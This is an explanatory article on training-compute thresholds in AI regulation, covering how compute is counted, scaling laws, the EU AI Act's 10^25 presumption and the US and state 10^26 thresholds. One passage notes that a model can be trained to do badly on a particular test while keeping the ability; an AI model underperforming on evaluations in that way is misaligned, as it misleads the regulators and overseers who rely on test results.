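# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and the risks they miss

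## What is training compute, and why do laws use it to select AI models?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use it to decide which models to regulate, by setting a cutoff usually called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the category with the heaviest duties if training it took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order, but state lawmakers later adopted the same threshold.

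Nobody can tell from a model's training compute alone what the model can do or whom it might harm. Lawmakers chose this measure mostly for practical reasons, and understanding them requires some idea of how companies build these models and what the measure counts.

### Operations, and how fast chips perform them

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each one is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.25. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the developer compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Each round takes a few operations per parameter. With billions of parameters and trillions of words, the total is so large that it is usually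 written as a power of ten.

Developers do most of this work in pre-training, a first large run on a broad mass of text that gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on narrower sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), reinforcement learning is the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Post-training used to take little compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of among general models. They therefore advised regulators to count only pre-training, but the EU did not follow this advice.

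Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes computing operations. One request takes far fewer operations than a training run, but a popular service handles so many requests that their total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The legal count covers only the operations used to make the model, so it excludes this total.

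Total operations are easy to confuse with operations per second, because chip makers advertise the rate and the abbreviations (FLOP and FLOP/s) differ by one letter. The article compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's rating the car's speed. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and take roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25.

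So developers run many chips at once. Take a cluster of 100,000 newer chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and suppose that they achieve 35% of that in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

The same cluster passes 10^25 in a little over three days.

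*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates the cost of each amount of compute. It assumes Nvidia H100 chips that rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% efficiency, using a short number format that allows 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Under these assumptions, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost about $69 million, while 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs raises the estimates to $104 million and $10.4 million. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. With Clark's number format and efficiency, the 100,000-chip cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks instead of 33 days, because multiplying shorter numbers is faster but still counts as one FLOP. Chip rental is also only part of a model's cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developing GPT-4,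 the company's 2023 model, cost "much more" than $100 million, although its training is estimated to have taken only about a fifth of 10^26 operations.

### Why more compute tends to mean a more able model

Companies pay these bills because more compute predictably lowers a model's error, which researchers measure as loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

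In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported in *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The depth or width of the network made little difference within a wide range. For compute, C, the law has the form

loss = a × C^(−k)

where a and k are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by the same factor. If k is 0.05, to take a round figure, the factor is 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Moving from 10^25 to 10^26 operations cuts the loss by about 11%, and the next 11% costs ten times as much again. Those are expensive gains, but they are predictable ones, and a developer who knows the recipe can say before the run starts roughly where the loss will land.

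Regulators care about what a model can do, which is harder to predict than its loss. Lower loss generally goes with better results on exams and practical tasks, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Early, small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10^22 FLOP the score jumped well above chance, and it kept rising with scale. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, where a model that gets four digits out of five right scores nothing, so steady progress looks sudden. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that all-or-nothing marking is often the kind that matters, since people want the sum to be correct and the self-driving car not to crash. That seems a sufficient answer for regulators, whatever causes the jumps. If dangerous abilities can appear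 without much warning, somebody should look closely at every model larger than the ones before it.

OpenAI recently published unusually direct evidence on how loss relates to ability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki supported this with the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code that they had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about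 seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

That fits the idea that a lower loss brings new abilities, but the slow stretch before 2026 complicates it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and attributed the progress between them almost entirely to post-training. These are one company's models on one small test set, but they suggest that although a large drop in loss is a good reason to expect a more able model, a nearly unchanged loss is a poor reason to rule one out.

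### The case for compute as the trigger

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, set out the fullest argument for using compute in law. It starts from the correlations just described, between compute and loss and between loss and ability. Ability in turn correlates with risk, partly because criminals can use a model that is good at finding software flaws, and partly because people rely more on a more capable model, so its mistakes do more damage.

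Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, since each of the three links is imperfect and the imperfections accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each link had a correlation of 0.8 and that nothing else connected compute to risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. They still favor using compute because it is so much easier to work with than anything closer to the danger.

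An engineer can easily calculate training compute, either from the hardware (number of chips, speed, hours, share of time in use) or from the model's design and the amount of data. There was no standard method when they wrote, but they did not think the details critical, because compute was growing about fourfold every year and would soon outweigh any error in the count. That is fair for a model well above or below the threshold, but the details matter a great deal to a company whose model lands close to it.

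A developer can also estimate its training compute before training starts, because renting tens of thousands of chips takes planning. The drafters of the EU Act relied on this when they expected companies to know in advance whether a model would cross the threshold. Early knowledge matters for duties that make sense only during training, such as guarding the parameters against theft. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could also check a developer's declared figure against billing records without seeing the training data or the model's design.

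A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, but if it cuts training compute without changing its methods, it gets a worse model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which Heim and Koessler class as ordinary progress in the field rather than evasion. That distinction matters when judging a company's motives, but it matters less to a regulator, because a capable model falls below the threshold either way. Heim and Koessler expected such shifts to be gradual and doubted that better post-training would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Much of their argument depends on those two forecasts.

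The last advantage is that training runs using more compute cost more, so a threshold can exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, close to Clark's estimate, so university laboratories and start-ups could train models without coming near that threshold. Clark was less sure that small developers were exempt in Europe. Many companies, probably including the French developer Mistral, had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than its lawmakers had expected. Heim and Koessler also cite research finding that the compute a dollar buys doubled about every two years, so a threshold will reach smaller companies over time unless lawmakers raise it.

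The two thresholds reflect how much compute the leading models used when lawmakers set them. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time, at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The American threshold was just above every existing model, so that it would cover the first models with unprecedented abilities. The European threshold covered the leading models of the time, which by the usual estimates included GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. A much lower threshold would have covered many more models. Only two models had used more than 10^23 operations by 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Neither number came from a measured level of danger. According to Heim and Koessler, regulators acted because these models might pose a high level of risk, though nobody was certain that they did.

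### Why lawmakers did not measure danger directly

When the EU and the Biden administration were drafting their rules, there was hardly any science to support a law based on the obvious alternative, which was to test what models can do and regulate the dangerous ones. The first paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities had appeared only in 2023. There were competing benchmarks for the same skill, small changes in the wording of a question could change a model's score, and evaluators could show that an ability was present far more easily than that it was absent. Estimating risk directly was even harder, because there was little historical data and a general-purpose system might do harm in an enormous range of ways.

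Some of the problems were legal, and better tests would not have solved them. A company needs to know whether a law applies to it before it spends money on training a model, but it can only test a model that already exists, at least in part. Two competent evaluators may also reach different verdicts on the same model, which invites disputes about who falls under the law. And regulators need an inexpensive way to choose which models to test, because otherwise they would have to test all of them, including the thousands that nobody has reason to fear.

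Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what to examine closely. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must assess the systemic risks they create once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a smaller platform might well do more harm than a larger one. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site in depth only after that check. User counts and concentrations are poor measures of harm, but officials can obtain them quickly and defend them in court.

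### A first filter

Heim and Koessler support the threshold only as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look. They argue that a crude proxy can justify light, provisional duties, but that burdensome and final ones need a better measure. A company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then determine which safeguards it must adopt. Heim and Koessler would let a few precautions, such as protecting the parameters from theft, apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the company may drop them if the tests show they were unnecessary. They also want most AI rules to have no compute test, since a biased hiring tool or a breach of privacy does harm whatever the size of the model.

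Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by drawing on safety engineering. Older industries use risk acceptance criteria, which are conditions under which an organisation may go ahead with something risky. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. People can argue over whether that limit is strict enough because it describes a chance of harm. They can't do the same with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which measures only computation. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues hold that a compute threshold should never define when a risky activity may go ahead.

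Koessler and colleagues would base decisions about safety measures mainly on capability thresholds, which are abilities that a company or regulator names in advance, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. A model that reaches one needs additional safety measures before its developer proceeds, and the developer may have to pause. They consider risk estimates the ideal basis for these decisions but too unreliable to settle them, so they would use the estimates chiefly to help set the capability thresholds. Under this approach, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations has not been shown to be safe, because these laws don't require its developer to test it. Tests of a model above the compute threshold may also find that it poses little danger.

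## What do the EU, federal and state thresholds say, and what follows from crossing them?

The compute thresholds in European and American law look more alike than the obligations they trigger. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and sells it in the EU must test it, secure it and reduce its risks, or face fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California's threshold is ten times higher, and a company that crosses it mostly has to publish documents. The table lists the main instruments. It includes a revoked order and a vetoed bill because the current American laws developed from them.

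| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | Legal effect | Other conditions | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, from Commission guidelines | Indicates that a model is general-purpose | Output of text or speech, or of images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
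| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | Presumption that the provider can contest | None; the Commission can also designate smaller models | The duties above, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Duty to report to the federal government | None | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
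| California SB 1047 | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | "Covered model" | Compute cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | "Frontier model" | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also need a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
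| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to SB 53 | Audit duty for large frontier developers only | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

### The EU's lower threshold

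The AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which it defines as models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The definition includes no compute threshold, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

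The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after reviewing its own examples. The models below 10^23 all came from universities and research non-profits, and the Commission did not think the Act should target them.

The 10^23 test is only an indication, and a model's actual range of abilities can override it in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather, while a model trained with fewer than 10^23 is general-purpose if its abilities are unusually wide. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

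Providers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence can skip most of the documentation, unless it is a model with systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if, as a rule of thumb, the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

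### What the presumption at 10^25 means

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute serves as evidence of it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as one of several relevant approximations of what a model can do.

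Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model crosses the threshold or the day the provider learns that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model crosses the threshold, since the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. A provider that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations should notify the Commission before the model exists and give its estimate to two significant figures. A provider whose estimate falls below 10^25 has to keep tracking the compute it actually uses, since later training can push the total over the threshold.

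The provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It might submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, to show that the model trails the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25, so a model just above the threshold should have an easier case than one at five times that amount. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers a risky model still risky with good safeguards and sees them as how the provider meets its duties. Those duties continue while the Commission decides. If it agrees with the provider, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

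The class is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission expects the required level of ability to rise. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could belong in the class one year, and its provider could have a good argument for removing it two years later. But Article 52 gives the provider no obvious way to make that argument then. Providers submit arguments against the presumption with their notification, and only providers of models that the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months.

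### Designation, and changing the number

The Commission can place a model in the EU's systemic-risk class even if its training compute was below the threshold, for example 9 × 10^24 operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already in the class. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the model's reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

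These criteria can cover factors that a count of training operations leaves out. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. The provider of a designated model takes on the systemic-risk duties when it learns of the decision. After six months, it can request a reassessment if it gives new reasons.

The Commission must notice a model below 10^25 before it can designate it, though. Providers below that threshold have no duty to notify anyone, so officials depend on the scientists' alerts, public information and the documentation they can request. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the threshold without notifying it. In that case the duties apply from the moment of crossing, and the provider may be fined for failing to notify.

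The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 directs it to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make the number outdated, and to add benchmarks where necessary. As of 27 July 2026, the official text still sets the threshold at 10^25. The EU can therefore correct a bad result from the count in three ways: the provider can contest it, the Commission can designate a model that the count missed, and the Commission can move the threshold.

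### Duties and enforcement in the EU

Article 55 lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's department for the Act); and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, so this work begins well before release.

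Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission has approved, and those that don't follow it must show that their own methods are adequate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the code's deadlines for incident reports with the American ones. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

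These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

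Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, sets out a procedure more intrusive than the Act's general wording suggests. The Commission can demand the same access to a model that the company's own employees have, including its parameters and source code, and can make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, on the basis of an apparent infringement.

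The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. It titled them "simple requests", but the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the name implied.

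### Where 10^26 came from

The higher American threshold, 10^26 operations, first appeared in Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies that were training a model above the threshold, or planned to, had to report to the federal government on the training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require them to adopt particular safeguards or wait for approval before releasing a model.

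For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, reporting started at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second, the capacity of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier calculation. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and all these figures were to apply only until the conditions were defined.

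By the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, state legislators had already borrowed its main threshold. CSIS describes the order as the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, and its threshold as the reference point for most of the state bills that followed. California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, uses the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and repeats its network speed and capacity figures in defining a computing cluster. South Korea's science ministry also used 10^26 in its 2025 draft decree implementing the country's AI Basic Act.

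The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models, and no other instrument in the table has a provision for them. SB 53 covers only models trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, so it excludes a model trained purely on genetic sequences, whatever its size. Such a model would normally fail the EU's general-purpose test as well. Training compute is a crude proxy for risk, and it works worst for small, specialised models that could help somebody make a pathogen.

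### Why the EU chose a lower number

EU negotiators were working on their rules for general-purpose models at about the time Biden signed the order. CSIS reports that they used the order's threshold as a benchmark, and they set their own at a tenth of it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the stated aim was to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. No existing model had reached the American threshold, so the EU's class would have been empty if the negotiators had adopted it.

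The EU could also set a low threshold because crossing it only creates a presumption, which a provider covered by mistake can contest. The American texts have no such procedure. The Commission estimated that reaching the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros, well above Clark's estimate, so it may be easier to reach than the Commission believed.

### SB 1047 and its cost test

SB 1047 would have required far more than the federal order. According to the bill's text in the AGORA database of AI legislation, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before starting training. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026 it would have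 needed an outside auditor every year.

The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At Clark's price of $69 million for 10^26 operations, a run has to reach about 1.45 × 10^26 before it costs $100 million, so the cost test would have been the stricter of the two. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, as Heim and Koessler reported, the effective threshold would also have doubled every two years, without any decision by lawmakers. The bill also adjusted the $100 million for inflation, which would have raised the threshold further. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the cost test would have stayed.

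Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he made the best-known objection to compute thresholds, that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the message in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing.

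Newsom then appointed a group of experts, which reported in June 2025 that no single threshold was adequate. The group cited Annex XIII as an example of a more flexible approach and urged lawmakers to create ways to change the metric as well as the threshold value.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold creates no presumption, and nobody can contest it or designate a model below it. Compute alone therefore decides whether a general-purpose model qualifies, however harmless or dangerous it is. A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, for example, is not a frontier model. The law only acknowledges the blind spot that Newsom had complained of. In its findings, the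 legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. Before releasing the model, it must publish a transparency report. This is essentially a product description that gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, none of which concerns danger. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is at imminent risk. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

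Large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have more demanding duties. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must also cover the company's safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of the model's parameters and its plans for incidents. The company must add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

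The state doesn't prescribe a level of safety, so each company chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards and must then keep to them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with €300 million in the EU for a company with €10 billion in turnover. These duties apply only to the company's frontier models, a limit that became important in the AI break-ins of 2026. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it.

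The law tests training compute first and then revenue, and each test exempts a different group. A start-up that raises enough money for a training run of 10^26 operations but has little revenue has to tell the public almost nothing about risk. A large company with a very capable model trained below 10^26 operations doesn't have to disclose anything about its risks under this law, whatever its revenue.

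### How California lost its power to update

According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (July 2025 hearing), the July version of the bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but only until 2027. From then on, the Attorney General could have redefined the term by regulation and would have had to review it every year.

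The bill did not let the Attorney General use that power to add poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new law. If the Attorney General concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a report to the Legislature. This only slightly resembles the EU's power of designation, to which CSIS compares it. The Commission can place a small model in the regulated class by its own decision, while California's Attorney General could only have asked legislators to act.

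Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the Attorney General's power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the Legislature should update the definitions, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The amendments also raised the revenue test, which the committee had added in July, from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee says the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

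The committee expected that these recommendations might include criteria based on a model's capabilities, not only compute or revenue. The statute makes that difficult because it directs the department to prefer definitions that a company can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple, can be applied before training, and is tolerably easy to verify, but a capability test cannot be applied before training. The department must also consider what other jurisdictions use, and many use 10^26. Unless it gives those instructions little weight, its most likely proposals are a different compute threshold or an additional condition, and either would need a vote of the Legislature.

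### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. CSIS reports that it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them (trained on their outputs) at a cost above $5 million. The drafters probably had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, a Chinese model released that January with a very low reported training cost. CSIS thought the distillation clause would have become outdated, because developers could build small, powerful models with other techniques. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the amended version follows SB 53 in setting thresholds of 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million.

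The amended act is stricter than California's in one respect, giving companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It lacks the whistleblower protections that earlier versions contained. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. It keeps California's reporting deadlines and adds a yearly independent audit, which California had dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state requires one. Audits begin in 2028. John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for AEI, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends their emphasis on disclosure, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

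Federal law no longer contains a compute threshold of this kind. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has had a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their models before release. If Congress passes a bill that defines frontier models, California's Department of Technology will have to align its recommended definitions with that definition, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

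## How is the count made, and which models are over the lines now?

Figures for a model's training compute are always estimates. Drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets affect how many operations the hardware performs, so developers estimate the total from quantities that are easier to observe. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) sets out two methods. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and their advice does not represent the Commission's position.

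### Two formulas

The first method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, 35% in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster and usually 20% to 60% for language models. The developer can look up all four quantities in its logs. An outsider might learn that a company ran such a cluster for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), but not how busy the chips were:

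at 20% utilisation: 100,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million × 0.2 ≈ 5 × 10^25

at 60% utilisation: 100,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million × 0.6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

The same public facts are therefore consistent with training compute at half the American threshold or well above it. Both totals would double at the same utilisation if the training run used the shorter number format that Clark assumed.

The second method needs no information about the chips:

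training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To predict one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the network for each token.

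DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has this design. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Training DeepSeek's model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The hardware method gives a rough check. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At a third of that speed, the chips would need 56 days to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a believable length for such a run.

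The short formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others and needs more computation as the text gets longer. The omission rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

The two methods agree less closely with each other. Across 23 estimates for which developers had published enough information to use both, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would make providers report both figures and take the geometric mean, although their annex recommends the harmonic mean. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the 10^25 threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it. This doesn't affect DeepSeek-V3's status, but a company close to the threshold could change its own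 by using a different average.

### What goes into the total

Both formulas leave open which computation to include, and the laws differ on this. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes computation for all activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is text that one model produces for training another. California's SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. Neither the recital nor SB 53 mentions abandoned training runs.

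Synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning can add substantially to the compute used in pre-training. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public databases on training compute, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on V3, took about 20% as much compute as pre-training V3.

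A hypothetical model used 7.5 × 10^24 operations of pre-training, with reinforcement learning and synthetic data in these same proportions. Its developer also discarded an earlier run of 2 × 10^24 operations.

| Work included | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler advised in 2024 | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning, as in SB 53 | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
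| The same plus synthetic data, as in Recital 111 | 1.09 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same plus the abandoned run | 1.29 × 10^25 | Yes |

A model ten times larger would cross 10^26 at the same row, so a company could truthfully say its model was below the American threshold even though a European counting rule would put it above.

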